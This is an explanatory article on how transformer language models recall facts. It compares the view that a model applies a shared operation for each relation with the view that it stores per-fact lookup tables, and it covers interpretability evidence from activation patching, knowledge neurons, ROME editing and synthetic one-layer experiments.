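# How to tell whether a language model applies a general relation operation or recalls memorized facts one by one

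## What are the two accounts of how a model recalls a fact?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns many facts from its training text, and researchers usually write each fact as a triple of subject (Poland), relation (capital of) and object (Warsaw). Given "The capital of Poland is", a well-trained model ranks "Warsaw" as the most likely continuation. Researchers investigate how the model does this through mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

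In a talk, *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, Pavlick (2024) compared two possible explanations of how a model recalls the capital of Poland. The model may have learned that the words "capital", "of" and "Poland" together make "Warsaw" likely. Or it may work out which function the prompt calls for, the one that maps France to Paris, and apply it to Poland. We need a rough idea of what is inside the network to state the difference exactly and see how to test it.

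### The parts of a transformer and the tools for studying them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at one token's position is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it and leaves the old contents in the sum:

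state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads. For each position, a head reads from the residual streams of that position and earlier ones, then adds the result to that position's stream. Only attention moves information between tokens. The other component, the feed-forward layer or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Many researchers think of MLPs as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the input triggers a stored output.

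After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers to see which words score highest there. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives "France" the highest score and "Paris" the third highest. The method is approximate because later layers may use information that never appears among the top words.

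Reading a state doesn't tell you whether the model uses it, so researchers also intervene. In ablation, they switch off a component and check which answers get worse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists variants that set the component's output to zero, replace it with an average, or replace it with the component's output on another input.

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. The saved activations come from the donor prompt and are inserted into the run on the receiver prompt. If the donor is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the receiver is "The Colosseum is in", a patch that changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" shows that the patched activations were enough, in that context,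 to produce the donor's answer. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

### The accounts, stated precisely

On the first account, the model has a shared operation for each relation, a single internal computation that turns every subject's representation into the corresponding object in the same way. The computation that takes Poland to Warsaw also takes Chad to N'Djamena. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) introduced the notation get_capital(x) for this idea, written like a function in code.

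In the second account, the model holds per-fact associations, which are stored links that each serve only one subject-relation pair. The model could lose the link from Poland's capital to Warsaw without affecting the link for Chad's capital, because the only connection between them is that people class both as capitals.

A third possibility, the two-part-key table, complicates many of the experiments because it shares features with both accounts. Like the second account, it has one entry per fact. But a subject signal and a relation signal together select the entry, as a row and a column pick out a cell in a spreadsheet. The signal for "capital of" is the same for every country, which resembles a shared operation even though each capital is stored separately.

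Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how a transformer could hold such a table. Their basic device is a single matrix. Give each key a random vector e of length one and each answer a vector u, and add up one product per fact:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + uₙeₙᵀ

Multiplying W by e₁ returns u₁ plus small error terms from the other facts, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The right answer therefore gets the highest score as long as the matrix doesn't store too many facts. For factual recall, the key has to combine a subject and a relation. In Nichani and colleagues' task, one subject token and one relation token sit among filler tokens, and the network must find both and give the answer stored for the pair. They proved that one attention layer followed by an MLP can do this perfectly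 if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

They also analysed how a simplified version of this network learns. For a while during training, its answer depends only on the relation, so a question about a capital gets a capital, though not necessarily the right one. A relation signal can therefore have a clear effect of its own even in a network that works purely as a lookup table.

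### Why correct answers cannot separate them

Correctly naming every country's capital is no evidence that a model uses a shared operation, because any finite table is also a function. A list of some 200 countries and their capitals completely defines get_capital for those countries. A network that ran one general procedure would therefore give the same outputs as one that stored each pair separately.

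The equivalence also holds inside the network. In a post on how models look up facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out that, over a finite set of inputs, every neuron can be described as a lookup table. If a neuron outputs 3 on LeBron James and 1 on Aaron Judge, one can write it as "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge + …", and the whole network becomes a sum of such tables. This description is exact, and it works equally well for a network that has learned a real rule, such as one that recognises handwritten digits, as long as the set of images is fixed in advance. Any network is therefore trivially a lookup table over a finite set of inputs. It is more useful to ask whether the network also has a better description, in terms of parts that many inputs share, and answering that requires looking inside it or trying inputs outside the set.

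A model's wrong answers reveal more about how it recalls facts than its right ones do. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. The networks were too small to store all the facts. Some could adjust the vector that stands for each subject. In others, those vectors stayed frozen at random values, so the facts had to be stored in later weights. Both kinds reached about 57% accuracy, but when the networks with adjustable vectors got a fact wrong, they gave the same subject's answer to a different relation 84% of the time, compared with 39% for the networks with frozen vectors.

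### Something about Poland has to be stored

No rule leads from the word "Poland" to the word "Warsaw". Google DeepMind's post calls tasks like this pure memorisation. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for example, doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. English plurals mostly follow a rule, but exceptions like "children" have to be learned one by one. The post calls such cases memorisation with rules of thumb, and guessing someone's native language from their name is probably another. Finding a shared operation for plurals is therefore only weak evidence about how a model recalls capitals.

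Every design has to store the facts somewhere. A random one-to-one assignment of 4,096 answers to 4,096 subjects takes about 43,000 bits to write down, and sixteen such assignments take about 690,000, whichever part of the network holds them. So get_capital cannot literally be a function that contains no facts and needs none. The network must store something specific to Poland, and the open question is where it stores this and whether the step that reads it is shared.

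Ravfogel and colleagues describe two concrete designs. In one, the MLP matches the exact subject-relation pair and returns the answer, so it needs about as many units as there are facts. In the other, each subject's vector contains the answers to all the questions one might ask about that subject, superimposed, and a small MLP picks out the one that the relation calls for. To find a capital, for example, this MLP does the same thing to every subject's vector and stores no capitals itself. It therefore performs a shared operation, although the facts about each subject are still memorised individually. The two designs need a similar total number of parameters, because the second moves the facts from the MLP into the subject vectors.

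The design a network ends up with may not be the one that is simpler or easier to learn. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that networks trained on small graphs drift towards storing the graph's structure in the arrangement of their vectors. They do this even though training can find plain pairwise storage in as few as two steps, and pairwise storage is at most about twice as complex. Large models may also use both designs. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, suggest that lookup-like computation fills in the subject's representation over the early and middle layers, and that the relation then selects from the result.

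### The three stages of recall

That suggestion rests on a description of recall that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, and that most later work starts from. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion, 28 layers), both tiny by current standards, on about 1,200 prompts each. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

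The model predicts the answer at the last token, and information from earlier tokens can reach that position only through attention. Geva and colleagues blocked this attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Blocking the last position from reading the subject tokens lowered the probability by up to 60%, with the largest drops in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking it from reading the remaining words, which carry the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, regardless of their order in the prompt.

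Meanwhile, the state at the last subject token has accumulated information about the subject. Read through the logit lens, the state for "Iron Man" yields "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues measured what share of the top 50 words at each layer also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's raw input vectors in GPT-2. Zeroing the outputs of early MLPs at that token, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

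In subject enrichment, the early and middle layers add many attributes to the subject's representation before the model selects one. In "Beats Music is owned by", the state at "Music" cannot depend on the relation, because "is owned by" comes later. In "The capital of Poland is", the relation comes first, so the state at "Poland" can depend on it, and further evidence is needed to show that enrichment ignores the relation.

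The last stage is extraction. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top word in the output of some attention layer at the last position. For MLPs, the figure was 31.3%. The attention heads did more than copy, since the answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's state.

It is much less clear whether extraction is a shared operation, and here the three-stage picture is compatible with both accounts. Geva and colleagues inspected the weights of the heads and found that in 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the link from subject to answer encoded in its own parameters. The heads with the most links held hundreds of them, so the extraction step itself stores some facts individually. In the other cases, the heads may be selecting the answer from an enriched subject, or the method may have missed the link, because it tests heads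 on raw token vectors and in a running model they work on enriched ones.

The same order appears in newer models. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and found that the relation begins to control the last position 10 to 16 layers before the subject does, even though information about the subject is present at its own token from the earliest layers.

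There is less support for the idea that each fact is stored in a particular MLP. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can give a particular answer. The set typically had about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, often with gaps between them. In about 80% of cases, they could also force the model to reach the same answer through a different, deeper set, though they could not tell whether it ever does so without intervention. So if an answer survives an ablation, that is only weak evidence that the ablated part was not involved. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also found differences between model families, with early MLPs mattering most in GPT-style models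 and facts concentrated more in attention in Qwen-based models.

A model may use two routes to produce even a single answer. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found this for prompts in which a date determines which fact holds. One route runs through the subject's enriched state. In the other, information about the date goes directly to the last position, where MLPs turn it into a preference for the right object. Most queries use both routes, and their contributions add up.

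## What does each account predict, and can a network learn a shared operation?

The capitals and main languages of Poland, France, Japan and Egypt are enough to show the difference between a lookup table and a shared operation. A lookup table stores these eight facts as separate entries: (Poland, capital) leads to Warsaw, (Poland, language) leads to Polish, and so on.

The alternative is a vector model, which gives each country eight numbers. The first four stand for Warsaw, Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, and the last four for Arabic, French, Japanese and Polish. A 1 marks the country's capital in the first half and its language in the second.

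| Country | Capital half | Language half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 |
| France | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| Japan | 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| Egypt | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 |

Each relation is a matrix with four rows and eight columns. The capital matrix is [I 0], where I is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, which copies its input, and 0 is a block of zeros. The language matrix is [0 I]. Multiplying Poland's vector by the capital matrix gives (1, 0, 0, 0), the code for Warsaw, and multiplying it by the language matrix gives (0, 0, 0, 1), the code for Polish. The same two matrices work for the other three countries. Both models score 8 out of 8, so we can't distinguish them by asking about these four countries.

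If we add an invented country, Norland, whose capital is also called Cairo and whose people speak Japanese, the table needs two new entries before it can return these facts. The vector model needs one new vector, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), from which the unchanged matrices return Cairo and Japanese.

The vector model saves no memory, because choosing one of four capitals and one of four languages takes 2 + 2 = 4 bits in either model. The difference is that the vector model stores Norland's two facts in Norland's vector, and the matrices used to read them out contain no facts about Norland or anywhere else. The matrices can stay the same size because Norland reuses existing answers. A capital called Norville would need a ninth position, and both matrices would have to grow.

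The vector model will also return a false answer if its vector is edited. If you overwrite the first half of Poland's vector with the code for Tokyo, the capital matrix returns Tokyo, and the language matrix still returns Polish.

### Predictions for the five tests

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) builds a two-part-key table from an MLP whose units square their inputs, and a simplified version works for the eight facts. Every country and every relation has its own signal of strength 1, and the MLP receives the sum of the two signals in the question. Each fact has one unit, which adds up its own country signal and its own relation signal and squares the total. When the question is the capital of Poland, the Warsaw unit matches both signals and outputs 2² = 4. The units for Polish, Paris, Tokyo and Cairo each match one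 signal and output 1. The other three output 0, so Warsaw has the highest output.

With all three designs on the table, their predictions look like this.

| Test | Per-fact association | Two-part-key table | Shared operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mechanism across subjects | Damage to a part removes single facts | Damage to the relation signal affects every capital; damage to an entry removes one fact | Damage to the reading step affects every capital; damage to a subject's vector affects that subject |
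| Rare or new entities | No answer until training adds the fact | No answer until training adds an entry | Right answer as soon as the subject's vector contains it |
| Patching the relation | Fails, because there is no separate relation signal to patch | Works for every stored pair | Works for every subject whose vector contains the answer |
| Composability | Works only for chains stored as facts in their own right | Works if an answer can serve as the next subject key | Works if the answer comes out as a complete subject vector |
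| Counterfactual facts | A false fact needs its own link | A false fact needs a changed entry | The reading step treats a false fact in the subject's vector like a true one |

Composability is a weaker test of a shared operation than it may seem. The toy vector model has a shared operation but can't chain it, because the capital matrix takes in eight numbers and puts out only four. The tests on new entities and counterfactual facts best distinguish a shared operation from a two-part-key table, because both require changing the table's weights but not the shared operation's.

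### Why patching the relation rules out so little

Suppose the receiver prompt is about the language of Poland and the donor prompt is about the capital of France. In the two-part-key table, replacing the receiver's language signal with the donor's capital signal changes the MLP's input to Poland plus capital. The score for Polish falls from 4 to 1, the score for Warsaw rises from 1 to 4, and the model outputs "Warsaw". The same patch works on France, Japan and Egypt.

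The model contains only eight separate entries, yet it responds as we would expect get_capital to, since the patch changes the relation and leaves the subject alone. The patch rules out a per-fact association whose key doesn't split into parts, such as a unit that recognises a single joint code for "capital of Poland", but it doesn't rule out a table of separate entries.

In the design that Nichani and colleagues proved to work, attention heads pick the subject and the relation out of the filler tokens and pass on the sum of the subject and relation vectors. The MLP then maps each sum to the answer stored for that pair. Replacing the relation vector in the sum therefore also changes the question as intended for every subject in the table.

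They also give a design with no MLP, in which recall works more like a vote. The subject's vector adds a vote for every answer that goes with that subject, and the relation's vector adds a vote for every answer that goes with that relation. In the toy example, Poland votes for Warsaw and Polish, while "capital" votes for all four capitals. Warsaw gets two votes and nothing else gets more than one. The relation's contribution here is identical for every country, and a patch would transfer it perfectly, but all it does is favour capitals in general. (During training this contribution can appear before the subject's, although Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, showed that the order depends on the optimizer.)

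Voting can produce ties when two relations share answers. Chopin was born in Żelazowa Wola and died in Paris. When a voting model is asked for his birthplace, both places get two votes. Paris gets one because it goes with Chopin and one because other people were born there. Nichani and colleagues avoid such ties by assuming that no two relations have an answer in common. Real relations often do, so a model that gets both birthplaces and places of death right for the same people needs more than voting.

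A model can also pass a generalization test by using a lookup table. Huang and colleagues froze a table of the kind described above (theirs is larger, with three units for every possible subject-answer pair, so that it can also look up a subject from an answer). They then trained only the attention pattern, on prompts that gave two subject-answer pairs and a third subject. The network had to identify the relation the pairs shared and then answer for the third subject. The researchers found that eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, and proved that the number needed grows very slowly with the number of stored facts. The network therefore answers correctly for subjects that never appeared in this training, using a pure lookup table. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that pretraining alone did not produce the skill, but fine-tuning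 on some subjects carried over to others.

In both cases, the held-out subjects were missing from the fine-tuning data, but the facts about them were already in the weights. A test can provide evidence about a shared operation only if it uses entities whose facts are not stored in the weights, or puts new facts directly into the subject's representation.

### Networks that can only learn a table

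Whether training produces a table or a shared operation depends a good deal on which parts of the network it can change. In Nichani and colleagues' main results, every token has a random vector that stays fixed. A random vector for Poland contains no information about Warsaw, so the attention or MLP weights have to store the facts, and any design needs more of these weights as facts are added. They proved that a perfect learner in this setting needs at least about S × R × log D bits outside the token vectors, where S is the number of subjects, R the number of relations and D the number of possible answers per relation. When they trained networks of many shapes, the maximum number of facts a network could store with 99% accuracy grew linearly with its total number of parameters.

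Nichani and colleagues argue for using fixed vectors, even though they sound artificial, because a large network uses the same token vectors for everything it does. A part of the network that handles one small task therefore can't rearrange them for that task.

Gradient descent can find such tables. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler task, with no relation, in which a network must find one marked token in a sequence and give the label stored for it. After three gradient steps, one small and two large, a network with fixed random vectors could store close to the maximum number of associations if the sequences were short. Longer sequences required either more parameters or more training examples.

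If the facts are in the MLP, replacing the MLP should replace the facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MLPs are Hebbians*. They trained a one-layer transformer on synthetic facts about books and their authors, around a frozen MLP that stored those facts. They then replaced the MLP with one that stored a revised list and changed nothing else. With 10% of the facts revised, the network scored 0.999 on a combined measure of whether revised facts change, whether the others stay the same, and whether the changes carry over to paraphrased prompts. The best existing editing method scored 0.550. Replacing the MLP made the network's predictions of all other text only slightly worse.

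Garcia and colleagues also proved a result that sounds like stronger evidence for lookup than it is. Write an MLP as B·φ(x), where φ(x) is the activity of its hidden units on input x and B is the output matrix. Let x₁, …, x_F be the stored inputs, y₁, …, y_F the MLP's outputs on them, and Σ the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. Then for every input z, as long as Σ has an inverse,

MLP(z) = (1/F) · [y₁K(x₁, z) + … + y_F K(x_F, z)], with K(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(z).

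This is a sum of stored answers, each weighted by how closely the current input matches its key. In the proof, substituting B·φ(xᵢ) for yᵢ turns the sum into B·Σ·Σ⁻¹·φ(z), which is B·φ(z). The proof doesn't depend on the MLP storing facts, so it also applies to an MLP that only copies half of its input, like the matrices in the toy example. Nearly any MLP can therefore be called a key-value memory, and the label doesn't show where the facts are. The swap does show where they are, at least for a one-layer network that Garcia and colleagues built around such an MLP.

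### A design in which the MLP only selects

Ravfogel and colleagues let training change the subject vectors and asked how much smaller the rest of the network could then be. In their setting, N subjects and R relations share one pool of N answers, and each relation assigns each subject a different answer, which is the harder case where voting fails.

Their construction is the toy vector model in a form that a transformer can run. Each of the N possible answers gets a code, a string of +1s and −1s of length 6 log₂N. For 4,096 answers, each code has 72 numbers. The dot product of a code with itself is then 72, while that of two different codes is at most 54, so the network can always tell them apart. A subject's vector is R of these codes placed end to end, one for each question about that subject. This equals a sum of R attribute vectors, each zero outside its own block.

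The relation doesn't arrive as a matrix, because the only thing a token can contribute is a vector. Relation number j has a vector of zeros with the number j in one extra position. Attention adds it to the subject's vector, and the MLP then has to let block j through and stop the others. For each block ℓ it computes a penalty f, which is 0 if ℓ = j and at least 2 otherwise, and for each number v in the block it outputs

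[v − f]₊ − [−v − f]₊

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with 0. With f = 0, an input of +1 gives 1 − 0 = 1 and an input of −1 gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the block passes unchanged. With f = 2, both brackets are negative for either input, and the output is 0. The MLP adds up the results, and only the code for the requested answer is left.

This takes 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions, or 1,153 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, and an MLP with a number of units of order R log N. Doubling the number of subjects adds 96 dimensions. In Nichani and colleagues' setting, it doubles the number of attention or MLP weights. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that R attention heads can do the selecting with no MLP at all, each head copying one block. A shared operation could therefore sit in either kind of component. (Their theorems extend to chained questions such as "the mother of the wife of x".)

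If every answer belongs to just one subject and one relation, the shared operation can be even simpler. The answer's vector can exactly equal the subject's vector plus the relation's vector, so the network can recall the answer with a single addition. The network still stores the facts, because each answer's vector encodes which subject and relation it belongs to. This method fails when two countries share a language, because one vector for "French" can't equal two different sums.

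### What training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might never reach them. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained their one-layer transformers, with either learned or frozen input vectors, on random facts about 4,096 subjects. They varied the number of relations from 2 to 16 and the vector length from 32 to 768 dimensions.

With learned vectors, the networks memorized everything at 128 dimensions or more, for any number of relations. With frozen vectors, they needed 512 dimensions to memorize the facts for 16 relations. Ravfogel and colleagues also fixed the number of relations at 8, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest dimension that gave 95% accuracy. For learned vectors, this dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. For frozen vectors, it grew roughly in proportion to the number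 of subjects when the MLP had a fixed width, and roughly with the square root of that number when the MLP widened along with the vectors. Square-root growth is expected if the MLP stores the facts as a table, because widening it along with the vectors makes the number of MLP weights grow with the square of the dimension.

Efficient storage doesn't by itself show how the network reads the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at this in three ways.

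For each relation, they first fitted a linear map from the subject's vector to the answer's vector, then tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. With learned vectors and enough dimensions, the maps were almost always right. With frozen vectors they were at chance, since a random vector contains no facts. Because the assignments are random, a map on learned vectors can succeed on a new subject only if that subject's vector already contains the answer in the same format as the other subjects' vectors.

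They then used these maps to change one fact at a time. For a chosen relation, they computed the smallest change to the subject's representation that would, according to the fitted map, replace one answer with another, the equivalent of writing Tokyo's code into Poland's capital half. They recorded A, how often the network's answer followed the change, and C, how often its answers to the other relations stayed as they were. Selectivity is the geometric mean of the two:

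selectivity = √(A × C)

A change that works 90% of the time but leaves only 40% of the other answers intact scores √0.36 = 0.6, and one that leaves none of them intact scores 0 however well it works. Selectivity was high in every configuration with enough capacity. This causal result matches what the shared-operation column of the table predicts for counterfactual facts. The scores are slightly too high, though, because each change depends on how many directions of the fitted map one keeps, and Ravfogel and colleagues reported the best setting for each configuration.

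The third experiment is the closest to adding Norland. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, including the MLP, and drew new random facts for all 4,096 subjects. They used the fitted maps to calculate the vector each subject would need to contain its new facts, put those vectors in, and tested the network without further training. If the MLP stored the old facts, accuracy would be at chance, about 1 in 4,096. They report substantial accuracy and conclude that the MLP had learned to select by relation from whatever the subject's vector contains.

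I'd call this the best evidence in the literature that a transformer can learn a shared operation in the sense used here.

This evidence is limited, though, because the new facts used the same relations and the same pool of answers, just as the Norland example reuses Cairo and Japanese. The comparison with frozen vectors is also weaker evidence than it appears. Accuracy fell to near chance with frozen vectors, but the method needs fitted maps that work and had none in that case, so the new subject vectors were close to random.

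### Wrong answers as evidence

Networks that are too small to store all their facts accurately make mistakes, and the two designs should make different kinds. If a subject's vector has too little room for 16 separate codes, the codes overlap, and the MLP picks out a blend of the right answer and the subject's other answers. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with 16 relations and learned vectors of 24, 32 and 48 dimensions, where accuracy was 6%, 13% and 59%. Between 78% and 84% of the errors gave the subject's answer for a different relation, which random guessing would do 0.37% of the time. Another 5% to 6% gave either the answer for a subject with a similar vector or an answer whose vector was close to that of the right answer.

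At 48 dimensions, the blend is visible in the probabilities. On average, the network assigned a probability of 36% to the right answer and 34% to the same subject's other 15 answers combined. When it was wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

The gap between frozen and learned vectors was 39% against 84% at about 57% accuracy, and it was wider in relative terms, at 10% against 78%, when both kinds of network got only around 7% of the facts right. But 10% and 39% are still far above chance, and the squaring table suggests why. When all relations share one pool of answers, every wrong answer scores at least 1, because it is the right answer for some other subject. The same subject's other answers score 2, closer than any other wrong answer to the right answer's 4. A table therefore also tends to give one of the subject's other answers when it is wrong, so the error pattern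 differs between the two designs only in degree. Applying this test to a language model would require knowing how often a table of the same accuracy makes such errors, and nobody has that figure for a pretrained model.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* found the same dependence on trainable vectors in networks that memorized small graphs. When the vectors were frozen and only one layer was trained, the networks stored the connections as a lookup table. When the vectors were trainable, the structured arrangement formed after around a hundred steps in one example. It also formed without weight decay or dropout, two common training techniques that discourage brute-force memorization. So a network can form this arrangement instead of a lookup table even without a shortage of capacity.

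### The evidence from pretrained models

The fact that language models train their token vectors doesn't show which design they use. A name like "Iron Man" spans several tokens, so no single token vector can hold the facts about him. The nearest equivalent is the enriched state at the last subject token, and the layers that build this state may work as lookup tables.

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the predicted format in five models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Their data covered 42 relations and 4,610 subjects: people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation they fitted a probe, a simple map used to test what information a state contains. It mapped the subject's state to the output vector for the first token of the answer, and they tested it on subjects that were not used to fit it. Their score averages 1 divided by the rank of the right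 answer, so first place counts 1 and second place ½. At each model's best layer, the average score was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. For people, the raw input vectors already gave 0.44, and the score rose through the middle layers, as subject enrichment would predict.

The result held up on T-REx, a set of facts that other researchers had drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata. On facts that each model knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, against 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 85% for the languages a person speaks and 30% for place of birth. A probe can do well on languages by using rough cues such as the nationality of a name, so the birthplace figure is probably the better guide to how many individual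 facts are present in linear form. That figure is well above zero but far below the near-perfect readouts in the synthetic networks.

Part of that gap may come from how models split names into tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a small one-layer language model on about 184,000 sentences stating the same facts. The model recalled the facts 99.4% of the time. Probes on its input vectors found the right answer 71% of the time, compared with more than 97% in a similar experiment that gave each entity a single token.

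None of these probes intervenes on a pretrained model, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the mechanism outside their synthetic networks is only correlational. A linear map can read the answer from the subject's state even if the model never uses that form of the answer and instead gets it from a two-part-key table in later layers. In the synthetic networks, swapping one fact and replacing all of them ruled this out. A similar test in a pretrained model would rewrite a subject's state to contain a different capital, then check that the model gives the new capital and that its other answers about the country stay the same.

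## Do facts of one relation share components, or does each have its own?

The clearest evidence for a shared operation comes from one-layer networks trained on random facts. In pretrained language models, the earliest evidence suggested instead that the MLPs store facts one at a time.

### One neuron, one fact?

The hidden units of an MLP are called neurons. Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ, its key, and an output vector vᵢ, its value. Leaving out constant terms, the MLP's output on an input x is

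MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

where f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. Each neuron adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to how well the input matches its key. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what the keys and values of a trained model stand for. (The description is still in use: *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula.)

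The model had 16 layers and 65,536 neurons. For each of 160 sampled neurons, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. They found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows.

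A single neuron in these memories can serve many subjects, so the memories are not a list of separate facts. One neuron in layer 10, for example, responded to a "part of" relation in sentences about a team member, a delegate and a film on a top-fifty list. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

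Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, and 27,738 facts from 34 relations. They raised each neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across most wordings of the same fact, to filter out those that respond to grammar or single words.

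Each fact had an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons". Two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts from different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%.

The number of neurons per fact is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their filter until the average fell between two and five. Most of the answer's probability survived the ablation, so these neurons can't be its only source. An overlap of 1.23 means that roughly 30% of a fact's neurons also serve another typical fact of the same relation, which is a lot if each fact is stored separately. Some of this overlap may come from shared answers. Kuwait and Japan are both in Asia, for example, so a neuron that raises the probability of "Asia" would help with both.

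*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) raises the more basic objection that such neurons may reflect patterns of words rather than knowledge. Dai and colleagues' own examples are consistent with neurons that detect a familiar phrase. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on two sentences that called Dublin "the capital and largest city" of Ireland, and least active on sentences that mentioned Dublin and Ireland but didn't contain the word "capital".

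### Changing one fact at a time

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's input vectors, so that the model no longer gave the answer. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring the original activation at one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the answer came back. They found that MLPs in the early and middle layers were important at the last token of the subject.

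They then edited facts there with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats the output matrix W of one MLP as a store of associations. Suppose the subject produces the key k, and the edited model should respond with a new value v. The edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)bᵀ, with b chosen so that bᵀk = 1.

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For any other key, the output changes only to the extent that the key overlaps with b, so most other associations stay nearly the same. Meng and colleagues later extended the approach to 10,000 facts.

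Being able to change one fact by itself doesn't show that the fact has its own place in the model. The toy vector model with four countries allows single-fact edits even though every country goes through the same capital matrix. ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, where subject enrichment takes place, so a successful edit is compatible with a shared operation that reads the edited state later.

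The success of an edit is also poor evidence about where the original fact was. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers picked out by causal tracing do not predict which layers are best to edit. This may be because an edit leaves the old association in place and adds a stronger signal that drowns it out, which can be done at many layers. Thibodeau (2022) similarly argued that ROME may insert a "loud" fact.

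### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports some 1,500 athletes play. They narrowed the lookup down to five consecutive MLPs with about 50,000 neurons in total. These MLPs receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and turn it into a state from which one can read the sport. On a filtered set of names, this part of the model identified the correct sport 86% of the time.

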